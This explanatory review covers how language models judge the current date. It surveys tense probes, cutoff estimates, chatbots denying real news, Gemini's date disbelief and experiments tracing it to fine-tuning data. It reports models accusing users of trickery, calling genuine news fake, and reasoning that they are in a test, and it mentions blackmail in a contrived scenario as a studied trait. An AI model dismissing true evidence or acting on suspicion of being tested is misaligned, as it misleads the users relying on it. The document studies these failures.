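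JuICE does not need such a signal, because a person chooses in advance whether it makes the model rely on its context or its memory. The method can't determine which is right, so a model set to rely on its context is also more likely to follow a false document. JuICE also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to users of their commercial models.

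## What year does a language model think it is?

A language model with no clock and no date in its context has no single answer to this question. It states a year when asked, but it also implies one through its choice of tense, such as "In 2024 there was" or "In 2024 there will be". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured both years and found that models acquire them at different stages of training, and that changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

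### Two probes

The declarative current year is the year a model states. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. Models that had only been pretrained instead completed openings such as "Today, the year is".

The researchers infer the associative current year from the verb tense the model predicts. They give the model "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on, and record the probability of each possible next word. They count "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future.

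associative current year = first year for which P(past) < P(present or future)

Suppose a model gives the past tense a 70% probability after "In 2022 there" but only 40% after "In 2023 there", with nearly all the rest going to the present and future tenses. Its associative current year is then 2023. The five verbs received more than 90% of the probability on average in every pretrained model tested, so ignoring other words loses little. Six other sentence openings produced the same kind of switch in tense.

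### Estimating a cutoff from outside

Outsiders can use the tense year to estimate when a model's pretraining data ended. Across 13 pretrained models with known cutoffs, the estimate was off by 0.85 years on average. A version that also estimated the month was off by 0.75 years, though more than half of that error came from one model, whose cutoff it put five years too late. An older method was off by 2.71 years.

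Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the older method. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted each version. The measure is perplexity, where p is the probability the model gave to each token:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity, so the month with the lowest perplexity shows which version of Wikipedia the model learned best. The table compares the two methods on five of the 13 models.

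| Model | Training cutoff | Wikipedia method | Tense year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which Cheng and colleagues designed to date a single source within the training data, not the data as a whole. GPT-J's training data included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. The method identified that month exactly, but the comparison counts that result as a six-month error.

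RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of its Wikipedia text was older. Web archives contain many old copies of pages, and the software developers use to remove duplicates misses copies with small differences. A model with a 2023 cutoff can therefore have learned the 2019 version of an article best.

The tense probe's accuracy also looks less impressive compared with always guessing 2023. Since all 13 cutoffs fell in 2020 or 2023, that guess would have been off by only 1.15 years on average. The probe did separate the two groups, though, giving 2019 or 2020 for the five older models and 2021 to 2024 for the eight newer ones. Eight of its estimates were too early and one was too late.

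Both methods need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The news quiz by Pęzik and colleagues works on any model that answers questions. Their statistical procedure divides the dated scores into segments so that each score is close to its segment's average. It adds a penalty for each extra segment, so it reports a boundary only where scores drop enough to outweigh the penalty. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the last boundary fell in May 2024, three months before the declared cutoff.

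Estimates like these tend to be early partly because the training data contains relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff. Suppose websites publish 100 pages about an election in the first month and 20 a month for the next two years. Training data that ends after the first month can include at most 100 of the eventual 580 pages. Anthropic publishes both the date when a model's training data ends and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which marks the end of the period that the model knows well. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is February 2025. For Claude Fable 5.1, the two dates are the same.

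The training cutoffs that models state are often too early, too. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models for which both the developer and the model gave a cutoff. Seventeen models gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. Among the largest errors was GPT-OSS-120B's answer, which was nearly three years too early. Sparse data can hardly explain errors that large, and fine-tuning is a more likely cause.

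### Where the two years come from

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could follow both years through training. Pretraining had two stages, the first on general web text and the second on a smaller, more selective collection. The tense year of the 1-billion-parameter model was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second, and later training hardly changed it. The researchers also counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in the training text. The counts alone gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, each within a year of the model's tense year, which suggests that the tense year largely reflects patterns in the text.

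The model's stated year became consistent only during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Before SFT, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and its most likely answer had a probability of 6%. After SFT, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. The most common year in the fine-tuning examples was also 2023.

SFT might have helped simply by teaching the model to answer questions. To check, the researchers repeated SFT without any examples that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model then consistently answered 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers agree but was not enough to produce 2023. When the researchers instead shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by the same amount, to within a year.

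Example answers from an older teacher could pass on an outdated year in the same way. That would explain how a model can state a year well before its own cutoff, although the experiment didn't compare teachers.

### Attempts to change the year

The easiest way to change the year is to write "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt. The researchers tried this with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with system prompts giving the year as 2023. The stated year matched the new prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the tense year matched in only 1.7% (six cases). Without the dated fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

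Larger and newer models gave more varied results:

| Model | Stated year matched | Tense year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

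No model reliably changed both its stated year and its tense year, and model size predicted success poorly. The small OLMo model isn't typical of all the models, though. The largest Qwen model's tense year matched more than half of the targets, and in two models the tense year matched more often than the stated year.

The test is also harsher than ordinary use because it requires an exact match and most of the targets are years in which no model will ever be deployed. It is reasonable for a model trained on text about events in 2015 to keep using the past tense for them even if a prompt gives the year as 1900. The small OLMo model's tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the tense year did move to 2029. The paper doesn't give a success rate for the few years after the cutoff, which would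 be more informative.

The researchers also tried two ways of changing the small model's weights, without putting the new year in the prompt. They used the fine-tuning on shifted years described above and weight editing, which makes a targeted change to a few layers to alter a particular association. One edit targeted the stated year and another targeted the tense year. Each pair of years below gives the stated year first and the tense year second.

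| Target | Shifted fine-tuning data | Edit to stated year | Edit to tense year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
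| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues emphasise that shifting the data moved the tense year exactly to the target in only one of eight models. However, forward shifts, which are the kind a deployed model needs, worked better than backward ones. Shifting the data forwards by up to 35 years moved the tense year most of the way to the target, while shifting the data backwards never moved the tense year below 2020.

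But those forward shifts made the model's tense choices poor on both sides of the switching point. For the targets 2041 and 2058, its choices across all years had a worse logarithmic score than giving each tense 50% every time.

Each weight edit changed the year it targeted and had almost no effect on the other. The researchers tested the edits separately, so applying both might still change both years.

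### Tracing the years inside the model

To find out how a model uses a year to choose a tense, the researchers ran pairs of prompts through OLMo 2 7B, such as "In 1950, there" and "In 2060, there". While the model processed one prompt, they replaced a small part of its internal activity with the same part from the other prompt. They found a single direction in that activity, in effect one number, that carries the year's effect on tense. It appears at the position where the year ends in the prompt, from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32. Replacing that number made the model choose the tense that suited the other year.

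Control tests suggest the finding is real. Replacing the activity along a random direction gave the expected tense for only 14% of the pairs, the same share for which both years required the same tense anyway. The early layers seem to register any number that looks like a year. A value taken from a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945" worked in more than 90% of cases at several early layers, but rarely at the last ones.

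To study how the model states the current year, the researchers switched off parts of it, five layers at a time, and measured how the probability of its answer changed. The layers and words that mattered were different for "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and the most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, whatever that word was. In the tense prompts, the same method had shown that the influential word was the year itself.

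The researchers conclude that the two years depend on different causal pathways. Some difference was inevitable, because the model reads a year in the tense prompt but has to produce one in the other prompts. The editing results are more persuasive, because an edit could have changed both years and did not.

### Does the tense year affect answers?

Nobody has shown that an old tense year causes wrong answers when people use a model. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether models with older tense years repeat more stale facts or are more likely to doubt a date. The tense year may be little more than an association between written year numbers and verb tenses.

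Two of their own experiments suggest this. In one, they used prompts that named an event without its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events after their cutoff. In the other, they asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The pretrained models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81%. These models' tense years were within a year of their cutoff, so a recent tense year did not prevent stale answers.

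*Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in its title, and also when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would normally take "December" to mean the most recent one, so these answers are another sign that models lack a fixed sense of the current date. The post has only a few examples, though, and the word "still" may have suggested a period in the past.

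*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) came closer to testing how a date affects stale answers. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Twenty of the 67 models tested knew about the reform, but when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. The researchers then put the current date in the system prompt and asked about addresses that did not name a province. With reasoning switched off, ten of 12 models still gave the old province alone 68% to 100% of the time.

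These models had both the new fact and the date but usually did not combine them. The old addresses contained districts that no longer exist, which may have prompted the models to give the old answer. Phan and Nguyen also did not measure the models' tense years, so the cause could be something else.

### What a model with no clock should guess

A model with no date in its context shouldn't assume that it is still the year of its cutoff. The time since the cutoff consists of the delay before release and the time since then. If conversations are spread evenly over the model's period of use, then on average:

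expected date = cutoff + delay before release + half the period of use

The delay has often been shorter recently. In the data from Pęzik and colleagues, it was about 4 months for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. For the five models from 2026 compared at the start, it was 2 to 5 months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that cutoffs have been getting closer to release dates.

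The period of use is usually longer than the delay. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement date for Claude Sonnet 3.7 exactly 12 months after the date in the model's identifier. By the same count, Anthropic kept Claude 3 Haiku available for 25 months and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 after nearly 15.

With a four-month delay, the expected date is 10 months after the cutoff if people use the model for one year, and 16 months after if they use it for two. The most likely calendar year also depends on the month of the cutoff:

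| Cutoff at the end of | Period of use | Same year as cutoff | Next year | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 year | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| January | 2 years | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| June | 1 year | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| June | 2 years | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| August | 1 year | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| August | 2 years | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The year after the cutoff is the best single guess, or ties for it, in five of the six cases. The exception resembles Claude Fable 5, which has a January cutoff and came out in June. Even there, the best guess changes if Anthropic keeps the model available much longer than the promised year.

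Many people switch to a newer model when one appears, so conversations cluster soon after release and a model should guess a somewhat earlier date. But a model that judges its cutoff by how much it knows about recent months will place the cutoff too early, so it should guess later. The shift to a later date can be large. Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable to February 2025, its identifier dates from October 2025, and Anthropic promised to keep it until at least 15 October 2026. Halfway between the last two dates, the model would be about 14 months behind if it assumed the present was the end of its reliable knowledge.

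A good answer to "What year is it?" would therefore give the most likely year and the next most likely, and make clear that both are guesses. The model should also readily revise its guess when the context includes a date, because the guess covers a range of a year or more and even an ordinary timestamp is far more precise. A date one year past the cutoff is roughly what the model should have expected, so it gives little reason to suspect a mistake or a trick, though some models do.

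## Why do some models reject clear evidence of the date?

Researchers have traced date disbelief in one family of models, Google's Gemini, mostly to the example answers in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. Some well-known incidents look like date disbelief but happened because the chatbot never searched for the news.

### Denying the news without looking

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. A little before 9 am Eastern time, *Wired* asked four chatbots why the United States had done this. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", added that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or social media had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied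 that no credible reporting supported the question's premise.

Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. The capture had happened only hours earlier, so any correct account of it must have come from a search.

On 5 January, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT *Wired*'s question again. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly (CJR, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web*, 2026). The version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in two days. The Tow Center therefore attributes the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and money, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the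 question as "likely fraud", so it used less computation on the answer.

Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT within a couple of hours and suspects that OpenAI had patched that specific problem. The other explanation is unreliable routing, which should produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, so asking the question dozens of times in the first hour would have helped to tell the two apart. In either case, the news reports were probably not in ChatGPT's input when it denied the capture.

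This makes the case closer to repeating a stale fact than to rejecting evidence. The only sign of the capture in the context was the wording of the question, and people often ask questions with false premises. ChatGPT was wrong to state with certainty that Maduro was still in power, because its training data had ended 15 months earlier. Perplexity dated its information to late 2025 but told the user that reports of a capture probably came from misinformation. The Tow Center warns that answers like these may persuade users that somebody has manipulated them.

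### Seeing the evidence and rejecting it

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024. BusinessGhana recounts that when Karpathy gave it the date, the model accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed what it called "dead giveaways" in the images.

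Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about Warren Buffett's investment in Google's parent company, and apologised.

The news was the same both times, but it reached the model by a different route. A user can forge a screenshot much more easily than the results of the model's own search, so it is reasonable to trust the search more. It is harder to defend Gemini's reports of supposed signs of forgery in the images, when it could have just said that it was unable to verify them. The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment similarly found more fault with the study that contradicted their beliefs.

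In January 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 denied that María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which she had received a few months before. Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, describes pasting in a *New York Times* passage that mentioned the award. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and suggested that the newspaper had confused the Nobel with the Sakharov Prize, a human rights award that the European Parliament gave Machado in 2024.

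The model could use the Sakharov Prize to explain the passage without changing its answer. This explanation weakens the evidence because it makes the passage more likely to appear even if Machado had not won the Nobel Prize. But a major newspaper rarely gets the winner of a Nobel Prize wrong, so the passage should still have greatly increased the model's probability that she had won.

Models that screen information for people can make the same mistake. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) reports a case from August 2026 at Workloft, a small firm that uses AI to select news. Anthropic had just announced a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. Workloft's news filter picked up the announcement, but the agent that reviewed the filter's selection judged it a probable hallucination. Anthropic's web page showed that it was real. Earlier, a panel of models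 had unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its dates looked like science fiction. Such rejections stopped after Workloft gave the models the current date.

Churchill points out that such mistakes attract little attention because they look like healthy scepticism. If an automated filter discards a true report, nobody may ever see it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem under controlled conditions. Models asked to grade answers against a reference became unreliable when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training.

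### Right answers from reasoning about a fictional present

A model can also look up the news and report it correctly while treating it as fiction in its reasoning. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) published examples from Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it had written in its reasoning that the 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term in the search results suggested an "alternate reality or satire".

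Another question was about the vice president hosting a podcast from the White House. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that somebody was testing how it handled such material. The prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, which the model took as further evidence for this. It then planned to answer as though the search results were real.

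According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but took a lot of time and text to get there. When jefftk asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility of a faulty system clock, then proposed presenting a "future forecast" as current news. If Gemini had given that forecast as its answer, a user could have mistaken the predictions for real events.

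Other users have reported more direct harm. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a developer describes giving Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date, which the model treated as a bug in the log. A contributor to *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* had a similar problem with network software. The model kept attributing the problem to a wrong system date, and the user went looking for a fault that did not exist. These are complaints on a support forum, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

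One of them, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, fits the earlier finding that the tense a model uses can be inconsistent with the year it states. While reviewing a long document, Gemini 2.5 correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025 but did not use it to put other dates in order. It then criticised the document for describing events from January 2025 as past, claiming they were still in the future.

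### Measuring date disbelief

A single conversation is weak evidence of how often a model doubts the date, because the same question can get different answers. In 2025, Schwartz repeatedly asked Google's AI search summaries whether it was 2025, and reported in *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* that the answer was no about a tenth of the time. One summary stated both that it was not 2025 and that the current year was 2025.

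In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a larger test with 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model reads each response, including the reasoning, and records whether the response expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that do.

Because the test covers the reasoning as well as the answer, it would catch the cases jefftk found. Asking for a summary is also a good choice, since the task gives the model no reason to discuss the date. The judging model only has to notice an expression of doubt, so stale knowledge should affect it less than it affected Workloft's judges. However, the researchers do not describe a matching set of documents with false dates, so the score cannot be used to identify a model that accepts every date.

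Gemini may not be unusual. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on three open-weight models and found that two of Google's Gemma models expressed disbelief about the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B did. The reader gave no figures or details of the prompts.

### Changing the teacher

The Google DeepMind team wanted to know why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the behaviour. They had reason to study SFT because they had reported in an earlier post that finished Gemini models scored about the same on most safety tests as versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. These tests included one of how often a model appears aware of being evaluated. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, therefore seemed to matter less than the team had expected. They do not claim that this holds for other developers' models.

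The new experiments used Olmo 3 for comparison because it doesn't show date disbelief and its SFT data is public. The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from that data and prepared four sets of responses. One set was the original Olmo responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately. Because the prompts and the starting model were always the same, any difference between the trained models had to come from the responses.

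Gemini 3 Flash showed date disbelief after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not after training on the Olmo responses. Among the named teachers, including Kimi and GLM, those with more date disbelief produced students with more of it. The students always showed less disbelief than their teachers, so training transferred only part of it.

The team also mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random. Disbelief about the date rose smoothly with the share of responses that came from Gemini. If the relationship is roughly proportional, replacing a random 7% of Gemini's responses with Olmo's should remove about 7% of the effect.

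Replacing the right 7% removed all of it. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's response or Olmo's mentioned a date. The researchers trained four more versions of the model, in which they either chose the teacher for those prompts or deleted them:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo | No |
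| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Deleted | Gemini | Yes |

The last row shows that the trait survived when Gemini's responses to the date prompts were deleted, which means that the other 9,266 Gemini responses could also produce it. This is surprising because the responses to the date prompts were enough to cause the trait when everything else came from Olmo.

Replacement probably works better because it gives the model something else to imitate. The Olmo responses contain hundreds of examples of handling dates normally. After deletion, the model has no such examples and has to generalize from the rest of its data. The second row supports this explanation. That model also had no date prompts, but the rest of its data came from Olmo, and it did not doubt the date.

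Each result apparently comes from a single training run, and 10,000 examples is a small dataset for SFT. The researchers also chose the groups of prompts by guessing which ones might matter. Still, the effect was far larger than expected from the random mixtures, and it appeared in both directions.

### Which explanations survive

Before the experiments, the team listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. They tested these on three traits: date disbelief, expressing negative emotion after a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The table applies the results to date disbelief.

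| Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The model infers from all its SFT data what kind of assistant it is, and that kind of assistant doubts dates | Still possible |
| SFT leads the model to identify as Gemini and adopt a Gemini character it learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
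| Unrelated data carries a hidden signal between models with the same starting weights, known as subliminal learning | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights |
| The SFT prompts don't show how to treat dates, so the model falls back on pretraining | Contradicted, because the prompts stayed the same and the result changed |
| The SFT prompts themselves cause the trait | Contradicted for the same reason |
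| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever happens in SFT | Contradicted, because the Olmo responses removed it |

The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. One is that Gemini's responses to ordinary questions may occasionally call a recent product "hypothetical", which a filter that looks for dates would miss, and the student could generalise from these remarks. The other is that no single response expresses doubt about the date, but together the responses may resemble the work of an assistant that would doubt it. The team considers the smooth effect of random mixing mild evidence for the second explanation but leaves the question open.

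The experiments also don't explain how the first teacher acquired the habit. They show only that Gemini 3 Flash can learn it from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users were already complaining about Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so the habit may have passed from one generation of models to the next through SFT data. It could also have started with text written before 2025, which would mention 2026 mostly in predictions, plans and fiction. The study tested neither possibility.

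### Does the model doubt the date because it suspects a test?

Gemini's reasoning sometimes mentions a test, so a general suspicion of being tested might make it doubt the date. The DeepMind experiments give some evidence against this. The researchers identified 2,327 prompts, more than three times the number of date prompts, on which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. They swapped those responses in the same way as the date responses, and date disbelief changed no more than they would expect from swapping that many responses at random.

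This evidence is weaker because another model chose the 2,327 prompts. Many of them may be false positives, since it would be surprising if almost a quarter of ordinary prompts led a model to wonder whether it was in a simulation. A more accurate selection might have had a larger effect.

The reasoning excerpts suggest that the models doubt the date before they find a reason to. Gemini gave jefftk a different explanation almost every time, including satire, fiction, a faulty clock, a request for predictions and a test. Gemini 2.5 often blamed typing errors. In each case, the model assumed that the newer date needed explaining. Its suspicion of a test may therefore be one of several explanations it produces to reconcile an old year with new evidence. However, Wallat and colleagues' experiments with changed facts showed that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer.

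Once a model has concluded that it is being tested, more evidence of the date will not change that conclusion. A realistic test that simulates 2026 would contain a 2026 date, news articles and search results, and so would a real conversation in 2026. Each item is therefore about as likely in a test as in a real conversation, so it is weak evidence for either. This could explain why the date in jefftk's prompt did not convince the model that the conversation was real, but the model was also wrong to count the date as evidence for a test.

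The theory is also not a good reason to think the year is 2024. Developers test a model after they have collected its training data, so even during a test, the date is usually past the model's cutoff. Some researchers invent dates, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, but a model that suspects this should use its own best guess at the date, usually the year after its cutoff.

### How much suspicion is reasonable?

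Models have good reasons to doubt what users tell them. In August 2026, the British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online.

Karpathy's conversation shows how such suspicion can go wrong. Suppose that if the year were still 2024, 1 user in 20 would fake evidence that it was 2025. Suppose also that if it really were 2025, every user could supply such evidence. The likelihood ratio is then:

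1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

Ten articles from the same user are not much stronger than one, because somebody who is willing to fake one can fake the rest. A search that the user does not control can add much more. The posterior depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Probability of 2025 before the evidence | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.95% |

A model that initially gives the true date a 1% probability can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still conclude that the user is probably lying. It would then accept the date after running its own search, as Gemini did. This is a reconstruction, and nobody knows whether Gemini's internal calculations resemble it. But it shows that a model can reject the correct date because of a bad prior rather than a failure to respond to evidence.

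The prior was bad because Gemini 3, which had training data from 2024, came out in November 2025, so the public could never have used it in 2024. The gap was even longer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jozefiak lists its cutoff as January 2025 and its release date as 19 February 2026, so every public conversation with it has taken place more than a year after its cutoff. Even before the user types anything, the probability that time has passed since a deployed model's cutoff is close to 100%.

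Doubt about particular events is easier to justify than doubt about the date. A model that knows a year has passed still has very little basis for judging whether US forces have captured a foreign president, and false reports of dramatic events are common. A model without search could reasonably have answered that it had no information from after its cutoff and could not confirm the capture.

A fake picture of an event is weak evidence about whether the event happened, because people make fakes of real events as well as imaginary ones. After Maduro's capture, EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that some widely shared photographs came from Google's AI tools. PolitiFact traced another image, which showed soldiers in combat uniform escorting Maduro, to a user who said he had made it with AI. In authentic pictures,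 the agents with him were not in that kind of uniform. The capture was still real. Even if Gemini had been right that Karpathy's images were fake, it would have had little reason to conclude that the year was 2024.

### Models released since mid-2026

It is not clear whether the newest models still do this. The DeepMind experiments used models from early 2026 or before, and nobody appears to have published date disbelief scores for models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence is Workloft's case from late August, but Churchill does not name the model that rejected Anthropic's announcement, so it may have been an older one. That agent also doubted an event rather than the date.

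Current models' training data still ends months before they are used. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a November test of puzzle solving, lists the developers' stated cutoffs for nine models, and none is later than June. But recent models have come out much sooner after their cutoffs than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A model that is only a few months behind will encounter fewer surprising events, and the date it is given will often fall in a year that its training data already covers.

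A low score on DeepMind's test would now be weaker evidence than before, because the test uses documents dated 2026, and a model trained on text from the first half of 2026 is unlikely to treat that year as implausible. The test would be more informative for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025. For most other current models, a comparable test needs documents dated 2027, which users will begin to supply that January.

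## What makes language models update better?

Prompts, search, written notes and training have all improved how models use new evidence, at least on some tasks. Few of these studies checked whether the improved model became easier to mislead.

### Stating the date

The easiest remedy is to put today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff in the prompt. A model given both can calculate how long ago its training data ended and identify which facts have probably changed since then.

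In Anthropic's chat apps, software adds the current date and time to the system prompt. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page of Anthropic's documentation, reproduces the English prompt from November. In it, Anthropic instructs the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would", May 2026 being the model's cutoff, when talking to somebody on the current date. Anthropic's prompt covers only its own apps, according to its *System Prompts* page, so developers who build their own products on Claude have to supply the date themselves.

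Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, a Japanese guide to writing prompts for Gemini, gives developers two lines to add to prompts for Gemini 3 Flash. One states the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and the other ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." That sentence will be out of date on 1 January 2027, so developers need to fill in the year automatically.

Researchers have rarely measured how much telling a model the date helps by itself. In the closest result, from Wallat and colleagues, a prompt with the date helped two models accept true changes, but it also asked them whether the answer might have changed. When given only the date, most models tested on Vietnam's merged provinces still gave the old provinces. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that stating the date often doesn't change a model's choice of tense.

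Adding the date has a small drawback. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same test questions for each date in 2024, changing only the date. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date, but the scores still varied. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
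|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| School mathematics | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Programming | 4.8 | 7.3 |

These gaps are between the best and worst of more than 360 runs, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary change of date. For Llama 3.1 8B on one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of average accuracy, or about half a percentage point for a model that scores 65%. Rewording the system prompt had an equally large effect. No date was consistently good or bad, so the date seems to act as random noise. The variation was larger when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, because a small change in its first words could lead to a different solution.

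This matters to people who compare models by fractions of a point, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise them to remove the date or to use a fixed date and report it. It is a weak reason to withhold the date from users. The experiment only compared different dates, so it doesn't show that including a date lowers accuracy.

### Instructions about later events

Anthropic also tells Claude that when it can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff. If somebody asks who holds an office, it should give its latest information and warn that this may be outdated. The prompts for two earlier models, from February and April 2026, contain a longer version of the same rule.

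ChatGPT flatly denied Maduro's capture, which a model following this rule would not have done. But the rule treats likely and unlikely claims alike. Suppose one user tells the model that Harwick has elected a new mayor, and another that Harwick has declared independence. The model can verify neither claim, so under the rule it should give both users the same neutral reply, even though the first claim is much more likely. If the model applies the rule literally to a newspaper report a user pastes in, it will underreact to good evidence. Anthropic publishes the rule without any measurement of how well it works.

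To a model with old knowledge, a question about a recent event looks like a question with a false premise. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified its guidance on how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Developers can also describe individual events in the prompt, as Anthropic did with the suspension of Claude Fable 5. That notice will go out of date too, so Anthropic tells the model to look for newer information when it can search. Developers also have to keep such text up to date. Between 30 October and 9 November, for example, Anthropic edited the prompt to list Claude Fable 5.2 instead of 5.1 among its newest models. A company can do this for a few facts about its own products, but not for all the world's news.

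### Deciding to search

Search can supply recent news, but only if it is triggered. In some products an automated router decides whether to search, and in others the model calls a search tool itself. CJR reports that companies do not disclose how their routers work, and it suspects that the rules change constantly.

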